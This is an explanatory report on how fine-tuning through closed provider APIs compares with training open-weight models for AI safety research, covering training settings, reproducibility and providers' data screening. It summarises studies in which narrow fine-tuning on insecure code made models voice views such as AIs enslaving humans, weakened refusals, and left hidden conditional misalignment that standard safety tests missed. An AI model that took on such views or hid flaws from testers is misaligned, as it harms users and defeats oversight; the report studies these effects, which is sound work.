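# Provider fine-tuning APIs and open-weight models in AI safety research

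## What fine-tuning is and why safety researchers use it

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, which changes the model's weights. In pretraining, a large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions, and their customers may fine-tune it again for a house style or a specialised task. Safety researchers fine-tune models as experiments, to see how training on data they have chosen changes a model's behaviour.

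Some safety researchers work on closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Outsiders can use these models only through the developer's or a partner's service. Other researchers use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not the training data are public. The choice affects nearly every part of an experiment, including what other researchers can check afterwards.

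### What happens in a training run

The weights are the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them, that turn an input text into a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a single number that is high when the model gives low probability to the text it should produce. For a prompt $x$ and a wanted answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_T$, the usual loss is

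$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6.

The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss $L$ would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step changes the weights $\theta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$. The learning rate, $\eta$, is usually smaller in fine-tuning than in pretraining. For example, OLMo 2's developers used a peak rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for pretraining and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ for supervised fine-tuning (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

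A batch is the group of examples used in one gradient step, and an epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained models on 5,400 coding examples for one epoch with a batch size of 128, which takes 43 steps, the last on a partial batch. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, used a batch size of 4 for a similar experiment, and at that size 6,000 examples take 1,500 steps. Learning rate, batch size and number of epochs are hyperparameters, or settings of the training procedure, and two runs on the same data can differ a good deal because of them.

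### Three methods, and LoRA

In supervised fine-tuning, the researcher supplies prompts with the answers the model should give, and training lowers the loss given above. The sum runs over the answer only, so the model learns to write answers. One or two epochs are normal. The datasets can be tiny. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50.

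Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a dispreferred one $y_l$. Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model on such pairs and then used reinforcement learning to chase its scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one loss can replace both stages:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

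Training averages this loss over all the pairs. The quantity $s(y)$ measures how far training has raised the probability of an answer $y$. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, normally a copy from before the run, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model near the reference. At the first step the two models are identical, so $s$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the preferred answer relative to the other, and pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly get more weight. One weakness, which Lambert points out, is that only the gap between the two answers counts, so the probability of both can fall, provided the dispreferred one falls further, and the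 lost probability may go to answers that appear nowhere in the data.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes several attempts at each question, a grader scores them, and gradient steps make the high-scoring attempts more likely. The model doesn't need example answers to copy. The grader can be a simple program. For example, if the question asks for the sum of all primes below 20, the program gives a score of 1 if the model's final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. The model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong, because every attempt earns the same score. Lambert notes that such training can run for hundreds or thousands of epochs over the same few questions.

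Any of these methods can update all the weights or only a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes the second course. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ in the model with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

$W$ is the original matrix, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and it stays fixed. Training changes only $B$, which is $m$ by $r$, and $A$, which is $r$ by $n$. The researcher sets the rank, $r$, far below $m$ and $n$. The constant $\alpha$ scales the addition, and *Randomized Asymmetric Chain of LoRA* (2024) describes it as a kind of step size. With rank 32 and $\alpha = 64$, the values Schreiber and Goldstein used, the product $BA$ is doubled before it is added to $W$. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method, starts $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

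In GPT-3, a square matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers, whereas $B$ and $A$ at rank 4 hold about 98,000 between them. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 at that rank and reduced the file they had to save from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Researchers call this small file an adapter, and it works only when combined with the original model.

### Four arrangements

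A provider fine-tuning API is a service that trains a closed model on a customer's data and gives the customer access to the resulting model but not its weights. With OpenAI's service, which the company is closing in January 2027, the customer uploads a file of examples, picks a model and a method, and starts the job. When training ends, the customer receives an identifier for the new model and can prompt it like any other OpenAI model. OpenAI also saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from each of the last three epochs of training, and the customer can prompt those too. Customers can't see the training itself. Lambert writes that such services generally use a method such as LoRA, while Costa and Vicente describe their OpenAI runs as full-weight fine-tuning. OpenAI's guide says only that the company uses the data to update the model's weights.

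A managed training service uses its own hardware to run a researcher's training code on open-weight models. Costa and Vicente used one such service, Tinker, to train their Qwen models, which are made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The researcher typically gets a LoRA adapter and, if the service allows the download, can load it onto any copy of the same base model.

Local training means training an open-weight model on hardware and software the researcher controls. The researcher has the weights from before and after training, along with whatever they chose to record during it. Saving frequent checkpoints lets them study training dynamics, meaning how a model's loss, behaviour and internal states change during training. They can also share the trained model within the terms of its licence, which vary between models. Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists permissive licences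 for Qwen and DeepSeek models but revenue thresholds and use restrictions for several others.

The last arrangement is local training of a fully open model, which is an open-weight model released with its training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints. Lambert names Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM among the examples, and considers Nvidia's Nemotron models partway there because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their data. With a fully open model, if an odd opinion appears in the outputs after fine-tuning, researchers can search the pretraining text for it and test earlier checkpoints for signs of it. They can't do this with Qwen or DeepSeek, which are released without their pretraining data or intermediate checkpoints.

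### Why safety researchers fine-tune

One reason safety researchers fine-tune models is to find out whether further training weakens safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and customers then train the models further. Costa and Vicente cite earlier work in which small adversarial datasets, LoRA updates that took little compute, and even harmless data weakened those refusals. In their own experiments, they scored models for alignment from 0 to 100. Qwen3-235B fell from 93.1 to 61.0 after training on insecure code, and to 82.1 when trained on secure code instead as a control, so about a third of the drop occurred even with harmless data. The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o did not fall after training on secure code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tries to trace the damage to particular training examples by comparing gradients, which requires access to the model's weights.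 Filtering data with gradients from one Qwen model made several model families safer. The same technique was much less reliable on insecure code, where it linked training examples to harmful answers with a score of 0.865 in a Mistral model but only 0.604 in a Qwen model (0.5 is chance).

Researchers also use fine-tuning to study how narrow training generalises. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, becomes harmful in many other ways. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first published the finding in 2025 and restated it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave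 misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, for instance asserting that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. With the later GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. There was no comparable change when the user in the training examples openly asked for insecure code, say for a class, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code matters as well as the code itself. The 20% figure rests on eight questions picked for their interesting results, and Schreiber and Goldstein note that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. But the effect in GPT-4o has held up in other studies. Schreiber and Goldstein found it again with their own set of 240 prompts, and in Costa and Vicente's runs GPT-4o's alignment score dropped from 93.2 to 67.7.

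A third use is to build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it. They are especially useful for checking whether safety tests detect such flaws. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers, as a developer might do to repair a faulty model. The repaired models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but some misaligned answers returned when the prompts resembled the original coding data. A tester who didn't know how the models had been trained would have passed them, but the researchers knew to keep looking because they had introduced the flaw themselves.

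### Four ways to check a result

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a Llama model on insecure code, then asks it 115 questions unrelated to programming, and it answers 72 of them with code. Other people might want to check that number, and "check" could mean four different things.

Repeatability means that measuring the same trained model again gives the same result. Language models pick their words partly at random, so results can differ between measurements. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a fresh set of answers to the same 115 prompts moved the Llama total from 72 to 83, although the weights had not changed. More questions, or more answers to each, would make the figure more stable.

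Reproducibility means that training again with the same model, data and settings gives the same result. To test this, our researcher would go back to the original Llama, repeat the whole run and count again. If the second model scored 80, the researcher could conclude little from the difference, because the first model's own scores differed by more when it was asked twice. A full account of the settings includes the seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the data. The seed can affect the result, as it did when Schreiber and Goldstein trained Llama-3.1-70B on insecure code with two seeds and found significant misalignment with only one.

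Replication means testing the same claim on a different model or with a different setup. *Actionable Activation Directions* replicates the code-counting claim, reporting large increases in Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models too. However, that claim concerns behavior such as answering a question about dinner with a Python script, which is odd but hardly malicious. Results on actual misalignment in open-weight models are mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein found it with both seeds in only 2 of 12 such models, each above 200 billion parameters (weights), and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models in which the rate stayed well under 1%. The choice of data seems to explain part of this variation. Betley and colleagues cite a line of work on open models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, in which experiments with bad medical, financial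 and sporting advice reached misalignment rates of up to 40%.

Auditability means that someone outside the study can check how the researchers trained the model and what it does. For the Llama model, an outsider would need the training examples, the code and settings, and the adapter itself, so that they could ask the model questions beyond the original 115. A result can meet the other three criteria and still not be auditable if only the people who made the model can run it.

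So far, emergent misalignment has appeared more reliably in OpenAI's closed models than in open-weight models, but only open-weight models let a researcher examine their internals, retrain them at will and share them with critics. The strength of the case for doing fine-tuning research on open-weight models depends on which safety claims require access to the weights and which a researcher can support through a provider's API alone.

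## Which training settings a researcher can control

A researcher who trains a model locally can choose every setting of the run. A provider's API lets the researcher choose only a few settings, and the provider chooses the rest and does not publish most of them. This section covers OpenAI's API, where the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 experiments took place, and Microsoft's separate service for training many of the same models. By June 2026 OpenAI had closed its fine-tuning platform to all but existing customers, according to a notice in its *Fine-tuning best practices*.

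### What OpenAI's customers can set

OpenAI's reference page *Create fine-tuning job* lists four settings that apply to all three training methods and five that each apply to only one.

| Setting | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | yes | yes | yes | 1 to 50 |
| Batch size | yes | yes | yes | 1 to 256 |
| Learning-rate multiplier | yes | yes | yes | any number above 0 |
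| Seed | yes | yes | yes | 0 to 2,147,483,647 |
| Beta | no | yes | no | above 0, up to 2 |
| Compute multiplier | no | no | yes | above 0.00001, up to 10 |
| Evaluation interval | no | no | yes | 1 step or more |
| Evaluation samples | no | no | yes | 1 or more |
| Reasoning effort | no | no | yes | default, low, medium or high |

Beta is the constant in DPO that keeps the model near its starting point. The compute multiplier scales the computing used to explore possible answers during reinforcement fine-tuning. The two evaluation settings determine how often the service tests the model during a run and how many samples it generates for each test.

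Customers have the most freedom in reinforcement fine-tuning, because they supply the grader that determines which behaviour is rewarded. The grader can be an exact text match, one of eleven measures of text similarity, a Python program, another language model that scores the answers, or a formula that combines several of these. In supervised fine-tuning, customers have little control over the loss. They can give an assistant's message in the training file a weight of 0, so that training skips it. The only other weight is 1, so a researcher who wants one example to count double has to include it twice.

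Every numerical setting except the seed starts on "auto", which lets OpenAI pick the value. OpenAI advises customers to leave epochs, batch size and learning-rate multiplier on "auto" for a first run, and says it bases the defaults on the size of the dataset. For later runs, it suggests one or two more epochs if the model doesn't follow the training data closely enough, one or two fewer if the answers have become too alike, and a higher learning-rate multiplier if the model doesn't seem to be converging.

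OpenAI's guide doesn't give the rule behind "auto", but Microsoft publishes part of its own in *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. As of May 2026, the automatic batch size was 0.2% of the number of training examples, up to a maximum of 256. An epoch therefore takes about $N / 0.002N = 500$ steps for a dataset of $N$ examples, until the batch size reaches its maximum at 128,000 examples. For the 6,000 examples of insecure code used in the emergent misalignment experiments, the rule gives a batch size of 12 and 500 steps, whereas Costa and Vicente set the batch size to 4 by hand and got 1,500 steps.

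Papers also tend to omit training details when the settings are automatic. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and two open-weight models. They describe the GPT-4.1 recipe in one sentence (OpenAI's API, automatically selected hyperparameters, one epoch) and the open-weight recipe in a 17-row table. They could probably have added a little more about GPT-4.1, since OpenAI's record of a supervised job includes a hyperparameters field. That field is empty for DPO and reinforcement jobs.

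### What OpenAI doesn't expose

OpenAI's parameter list doesn't include the underlying learning rate (which the multiplier scales), the schedule (how the learning rate rises and falls over the run), or the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights). Customers also can't choose which layers to train, set a LoRA rank, or write their own loss function. The list doesn't show whether the service uses LoRA at all.

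OpenAI's customers can set the batch size, though Schreiber and Goldstein mistakenly list it among the settings that OpenAI withholds. The maximum seems to vary. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) could go no higher than 32 when they trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's web interface in June 2025 for *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They had used 64 for their open-weight models, so they couldn't match even this setting between the two halves of their study.

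Some of the missing settings matter more than they appear to. Tagade and colleagues report in one row of a table that they used rank-stabilised LoRA, which multiplies the added matrices by $\alpha / \sqrt{r}$ rather than the usual $\alpha / r$. With their values of $r = 32$ and $\alpha = 64$, the factor is about 11 instead of 2. Two papers could both report "rank 32, alpha 64" and differ more than fivefold in how strongly the adapter acts on the model at the start of training.

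The fixed loss function rules out some experiments and makes others awkward. Costa and Vicente propose one of the awkward kind. They suspect that harmful training damages a model's ability to play distinct characters, and they would like to train a model on harmful data while a second term in the loss keeps its in-character answers close to those of the original model. An OpenAI customer can't add that term. A customer could get near it by sampling in-character answers from the original model and mixing them into the training file. Averaged over many samples, the usual loss on such answers is

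$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_0}\left[\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = D_{\text{KL}}(P_0 \,\|\, P_\theta) + \text{constant}$$

where $P_0$ is the original model, $P_\theta$ is the model in training, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second has moved from the first. Lowering this loss pulls the model back towards the original. The share of such examples in the file then does the job of the weight on the second term, though less precisely.

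Other training methods have no such substitute. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work on concept ablation fine-tuning, in which researchers suppress chosen concepts in the model's activations during training. The method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two open-weight models. It requires access to the activations at every training step, which no setting in OpenAI's list provides.

The available training methods also depend on the model. In May 2026 Microsoft offered supervised fine-tuning for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families and DPO for most of them, but reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini and, in a private preview, GPT-5. Researchers using Microsoft's service therefore couldn't compare how much supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning damage the safeguards of the same OpenAI model.

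### Why a multiplier is not a learning rate

The learning rate in a run on OpenAI's service is

$$\eta = m \times \eta_0$$

where $m$ is the multiplier that the customer sets and $\eta_0$ is a default that OpenAI doesn't disclose. Within a single model the multiplier is still informative. If a researcher trains GPT-4o once with $m = 1$ and once with $m = 0.03$, as Schreiber and Goldstein did in effect to see whether gentler training reduces misalignment, the second rate is about 33 times lower than the first, whatever $\eta_0$ may be. This assumes only that OpenAI hasn't changed the default between the two runs.

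The multiplier is a poor guide to how learning rates compare between models, because each model may have a different default. If the default were $1 \times 10^{-5}$ for one model and $4 \times 10^{-5}$ for another, $m = 2$ would give rates of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $8 \times 10^{-5}$. Costa and Vicente used $m = 2$ for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o scored 67.7 out of 100 for alignment and GPT-4.1 scored 41.9. GPT-4.1 may be more susceptible to emergent misalignment, or its default rate may be higher. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate these two explanations using those runs. The same is true of the gap that Betley and colleagues found between the two models, unless they knew the actual rates.

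The learning rate multiplier is also hard to carry over to an open-weight model. Someone repeating a GPT-4o experiment on Qwen has to choose an actual learning rate, and they can't work it out from $m = 2$.

Microsoft does define its baseline, but its statements are hard to reconcile. In its guide, Microsoft defines the fine-tuning learning rate as the model's original pretraining rate times the multiplier, and recommends trying multipliers between 0.02 and 0.2. This is plausible, since OLMo 2's developers fine-tuned at about 0.03 times their peak pretraining rate. However, *GPT-4o Finetuning just keep running* (Nguyen, 2025), a question on Microsoft's support forum, includes a GPT-4o job log in which the service warned that a multiplier of 0.01 was low and recommended 1. Under the guide's definition, a multiplier of 1 would mean fine-tuning GPT-4o at its full pretraining rate, five times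 the highest rate recommended in the guide. Perhaps newer models have a different baseline and the guide is out of date. Either way, a customer who used the published definition to calculate the actual rate could be wrong by a large factor.

Customers can still search for a good multiplier by trial and error, but they pay for each training run. Fraser and colleagues paid $37.95 to train GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, for five epochs on 14,624 general instructions and answers from the public Dolly dataset. Trying five multipliers with five seeds each would have cost about $950.

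### Counting the steps

One quantity that a customer can work out exactly is the number of gradient steps:

$$\text{steps} = \left\lceil \frac{\text{examples} \times \text{epochs}}{\text{batch size}} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up, because the last batch may be only partly full. This is how 5,400 examples at a batch size of 128 come to 43 steps (the division gives 42.2) and 6,000 at a batch size of 4 to 1,500. (For several epochs, some training programs round up at the end of each epoch, which can add a few steps.)

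A job log that Fraser and colleagues reproduce confirms that on OpenAI's service, the number of steps per epoch is the number of examples divided by the batch size. Their 14,624 examples at a batch size of 32 make 457 steps per epoch, and the log lists checkpoints at steps 1,371 and 1,828, which are three and four times 457. So "batch size" has its ordinary meaning there, and customers can calculate the number of updates without seeing them.

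How much a model changes depends on the batch size and learning rate as well as the number of steps. A step that averages over 128 examples follows a less noisy gradient than one that averages over 4, so 1,500 small steps don't teach a model 35 times as much as 43 large ones. AdamW, a common optimiser, rescales gradients so that each weight moves by very roughly the learning rate at every step. Multiplying the number of steps by the average learning rate therefore gives a rough ceiling on how far a weight can move during the run. A researcher can compute this ceiling for an open-weight model but not for GPT-4o, where the step count is known but the learning rate isn't.

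### The GPT and Qwen recipes compared

Costa and Vicente trained two OpenAI models and two Qwen models on the same insecure code, with secure code as a control. They describe the training setups for both model families in an appendix to their May 2026 paper. For the OpenAI models, they copied the settings of Betley and colleagues.

| Setting | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on OpenAI's API | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, on Tinker |
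|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 1 | 1 |
| Batch size | 4 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 2 × an undisclosed default | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Schedule | undisclosed | linear decay, no warm-up |
| Optimiser | undisclosed | AdamW, no weight decay |
| Weights trained | all of them, according to Costa and Vicente | LoRA, rank 32 |
| Longest example | 65,536 tokens (OpenAI's limit) | 4,096 tokens |

The researchers matched the only two settings they could. Even the Qwen column is incomplete, because Tinker set the LoRA scaling constant $\alpha$ and determined which parts of the model received the adapter.

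The differences in training settings seem to have affected the results. Costa and Vicente had GPT-4o grade each model's answers for coherence from 0 to 100, separately from alignment. After training on secure code, which should be harmless, GPT-4o still scored 98.4 and GPT-4.1 scored 95.5, but Qwen3 dropped from 98.8 to 45.6 and Qwen3.5 from 96.7 to 76.7. The Qwen models may be more fragile, or a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ over 1,500 small steps may have been so harsh that GPT-4o would have broken down under it as well. To find out, someone would have to train both families at the same actual learning rate.

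This limits some of the paper's comparisons more than others. Within each model family, the secure and insecure versions were trained with the same recipe, including its hidden parts, so the recipe can't explain why the insecure version of GPT-4o scored lower for alignment than the secure one. Alignment also dropped after training on insecure code in all four models, and finding this under two quite different recipes makes the result more convincing. But ranking GPT-4o against Qwen3 by the size of the drop compares the recipes as well as the models.

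### Does OpenAI train all the weights?

The table's entry for OpenAI's models, "all of them", is disputed. Costa and Vicente don't cite a source for it, and Lambert expects such services to use something like LoRA. Fraser and colleagues, who used the service in June 2025, describe the method behind the "supervised fine-tuning" option as unspecified. At least one customer has asked OpenAI, in the forum post *Which fine tuning algorithms are offered?*, whether the company trains the full model or only certain layers. Neither OpenAI's parameter list nor its guide to best practices contains the answer.

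OpenAI seems more likely to use LoRA than full-weight training for its fine-tuning service. The best available evidence is that Microsoft says it uses LoRA on its own service, which supports GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so LoRA works for those models. OpenAI would also have a reason to use it, since a provider with thousands of customers can store a small adapter for each of them and keep one copy of the large model. But Microsoft runs its service separately, and OpenAI could do things differently. The claim that OpenAI uses full-weight training is an assumption until OpenAI confirms it.

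Whether OpenAI uses LoRA or trains all the weights matters when comparing closed and open-weight models. LoRA restricts the change in each weight matrix to a small number of independent directions (32 at rank 32), while full training has no such limit. If OpenAI trains all the weights, the stronger and more reliable emergent misalignment in GPT-4o might come partly from the training method, and researchers who use LoRA on Qwen or Llama would be running a different experiment. If OpenAI also uses LoRA, full training can't be part of the explanation.

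### When settings change the conclusion

Changing a single setting, such as the number of epochs, can reverse a finding. Fraser and colleagues had a small Llama model answer the questions in the Dolly dataset, then fine-tuned it on its own answers and counted how many of 440 harmful requests it fulfilled. After one epoch the model was safer than the original. With enough further epochs it became slightly less safe, so researchers who stopped at one epoch and researchers who trained for five could have drawn opposite conclusions from the same data.

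In other cases the settings change along with something else, and the reader can't tell which was responsible. Besides insecure code, Costa and Vicente tested bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports. They measured how much a model's average answers to a moral questionnaire varied between the characters it was playing. Insecure code raised this spread by 37% to 112% in their four main models, whereas the three kinds of bad advice raised it by 4% to 16% in two Qwen models. But for the bad advice they had also lowered the learning rate from $2 \times 10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ and raised the batch size from 4 to 16. With 6,000 examples, that means 375 steps instead of 1,500, each at a twentieth of the learning rate, so the rough limit on how far a weight can move is 80 times lower. Costa and Vicente warn that the settings may account for part of the difference, and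 readers could check this only because the full training recipe was visible.

The sharpest contrast between two studies is in their results for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein trained it on insecure code, with secure code as a control, and so did Costa and Vicente. Schreiber and Goldstein found their strongest emergent misalignment in this model. On a scale from 0 to 10, the insecure version scored 3.06 points below the control with one seed and 4.42 points below with the other, while the gap for GPT-4o was 2.38. Costa and Vicente left the model out of their main analysis. Their insecure version answered most questions with code, and they could score only 18 of its 240 answers. Its coherence fell from 96.0 to 7.4, but the control's also fell, to 28.1, so they concluded that the model was sensitive to fine-tuning in general and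 that the insecure code wasn't the main cause.

Both teams used LoRA at rank 32, but Schreiber and Goldstein took 43 large steps and Costa and Vicente about 1,500 small ones. The learning rates may also have differed. Costa and Vicente used $2 \times 10^{-4}$, while Schreiber and Goldstein used a rule of thumb to set a rate for each model and don't state the values. Training length mattered in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, where the same model showed no significant misalignment at step 8.

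The two teams also tested their models differently, so the settings aren't the only possible cause. Costa and Vicente asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Schreiber and Goldstein had the model complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. A model is probably less likely to write code when finishing a sentence about betrayal than when answering an open question. Schreiber and Goldstein also excluded answers in code from the scoring, so their model could have produced plenty of code without affecting the result. Their control had problems too, with 22% of its answers in a follow-up test counted as misaligned even without hostile instructions. This gives some support to Costa and Vicente's view that this model handles fine-tuning badly.

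DeepSeek-V3.1 is an open-weight model, so anyone with enough computing power can resolve the disagreement by training it with each recipe and running both tests on each resulting model. Nobody outside OpenAI could resolve a disagreement about GPT-4o this way if it were caused by a setting that OpenAI controls.

### When the defaults are enough

Many research questions don't need this much control. In *Finetuning*, a thread on OpenAI's customer forum, someone who appears to be on the company's staff says its research team has validated the defaults for many uses. If the question is what happens when ordinary customers upload a risky dataset and accept the defaults, testing the provider's recipe is more informative than testing a researcher's hand-tuned version. For example, Tagade and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 for one epoch on a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, with the other settings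 on automatic. Its average misalignment across four tests rose from 0.03 to 0.49, with five seeds. They didn't need to know the learning rate to show that such data can misalign GPT-4.1.

Fixed defaults also give a researcher less room to tune towards a result. If the training data have no real effect and a researcher tries every combination of three values for five settings, about 12 of the 243 recipes will look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Varying only epochs, batch size and learning-rate multiplier gives 27 recipes and one or two false positives, and leaving everything on automatic gives a single recipe.

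This is a fair but limited point in favour of the API. OpenAI's researchers presumably tested the defaults for how well models learn customers' tasks, so the defaults may not suit a study of side effects. According to the same forum reply, the ideal values also differ from model to model even on the same data, so using the automatic settings for two models doesn't make a comparison between them fair. A researcher who accepts every default can still choose among datasets, seeds and test questions, and the eight questions behind the original 20% figure for GPT-4o show how much the choice of questions can matter.

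Researchers who train locally can get most of the same protection by fixing their recipe in advance and reporting every run. Schreiber and Goldstein partly did this by reporting results for 12 open-weight models, nearly all with both seeds, including the six in which they found no emergent misalignment.

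## How providers handle training data and apply safety checks

OpenAI screens customers' training data, tests each model it trains for them, and monitors how they use it. These checks affect safety researchers more than most customers, because safety research often needs data that show bad behaviour. A researcher who trains locally can use such data without anyone's approval, but on a provider's service the same experiment may fail a check or run with safeguards the researcher can't see.

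### From upload to finished model

OpenAI takes training data as a JSONL file, a text file with one example per line. According to OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, each example for supervised fine-tuning is a conversation, while DPO uses pairs of answers, which need a different layout. The customer uploads the file, labels its purpose as "fine-tune", and receives an identifier to use when starting the job. OpenAI recommends keeping some examples out of the file to test the finished model.

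A log in the forum thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows that OpenAI's service validated the files in seven seconds, trained GPT-4.1 mini for 47 minutes, and then began evaluating the new model against the company's usage policies. An internal error interrupted the evaluation, and the whole job failed after three attempts, although training had finished normally. In a GPT-4o-mini run by Fraser and colleagues, the same kind of evaluation took 13 minutes, and OpenAI let them use the model only after it finished.

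OpenAI can also reject a job because of its training file. The error message, which a customer quotes in *Fine-tuning blocked*, gives two possible reasons: too many examples break the usage policies, or the file is meant to make the model produce outputs that break them. It doesn't identify the examples. OpenAI's public moderation model had flagged nothing in this customer's dataset, even at a very strict setting, and the customer had trained GPT-3.5 on the same data without trouble. The customer in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* also found no flagged examples. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, another customer complains that OpenAI was rejecting nearly every job, even though all the data had passed in earlier jobs.

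These customers may be wrong about their data, and outsiders can't inspect the files. If the customers are right, the screening is stricter than the public tool and varies between models and over time. OpenAI might then accept a dataset for one model but reject it for another, or a researcher might be unable to repeat an experiment that ran a few months earlier.

When a training file contains images, OpenAI may drop individual examples and train on the rest. A customer, wguo6358, reported in *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation* that the service was wrongly rejecting almost 80% of a set of industrial photographs. Some of the photographs turned out to contain human faces, which OpenAI doesn't allow. Someone who appears to work for OpenAI replied that the company had kept its error messages vague to prevent abuse, and that it can't tell customers exactly which examples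 it skipped unless the violations are bad enough to block the whole file.

A researcher in this position wouldn't know what the model had trained on. The run would also be shorter. If OpenAI dropped 80% of 6,000 examples, one epoch with a batch size of 4 would take 300 steps instead of 1,500. The staff reply concerns images, though, and the customers who complain about text files say OpenAI rejected the whole file.

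### How providers test the finished model

After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories. Six of them cover hate, threatening harassment, violence and self-harm, two cover sexual content, and one covers help with illicit acts. The other four are advice, propaganda, sensitive data and highly sensitive data. OpenAI defines these four only as content that violates its policies. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many of its answers fail in any one category. OpenAI tells the customer which categories the model failed, but its guide doesn't include the thresholds or the test prompts.

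Microsoft checks both the training data and the resulting model when it fine-tunes GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. The checks cover four categories: violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. If the data contain harmful content above a set severity, the job fails before training starts. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and refuses to deploy it if it produces harmful content too often. The customer learns which categories caused the failure but can't change the thresholds. Microsoft records only whether the model was deployable, so a researcher can't find out later how close the model came to the limit.

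Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either check. In the thread *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, an OpenAI customer described spending $500 on a run that OpenAI then flagged for harassment. The customer said the data taught a specialised programming language and contained no negative words. A research group on a small budget might avoid an experiment if a false alarm could cost it that much.

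### What providers keep and who can see it

Some safety datasets are confidential, for example because test questions become less useful if a future model has trained on the answers. The table compares the terms of OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which offers fine-tuning through Bedrock.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Amazon Bedrock | Local training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long the service keeps the training file | Until the customer deletes it | Until the customer deletes it | Until the job ends | The researcher decides |
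| Whether the provider trains its own models on it | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's permission | No | No provider involved |
| Which people may read prompts and answers | Authorised employees and specialist contractors | Authorised employees, if monitoring has flagged them | Nobody, according to AWS | Whoever the researcher allows |

OpenAI has had a policy of not training on API data since March 2023. It normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, but may keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs. A stricter option, Zero Data Retention, didn't cover fine-tuning as of November 2026, so OpenAI still stored the training file and the job until the customer deleted them.

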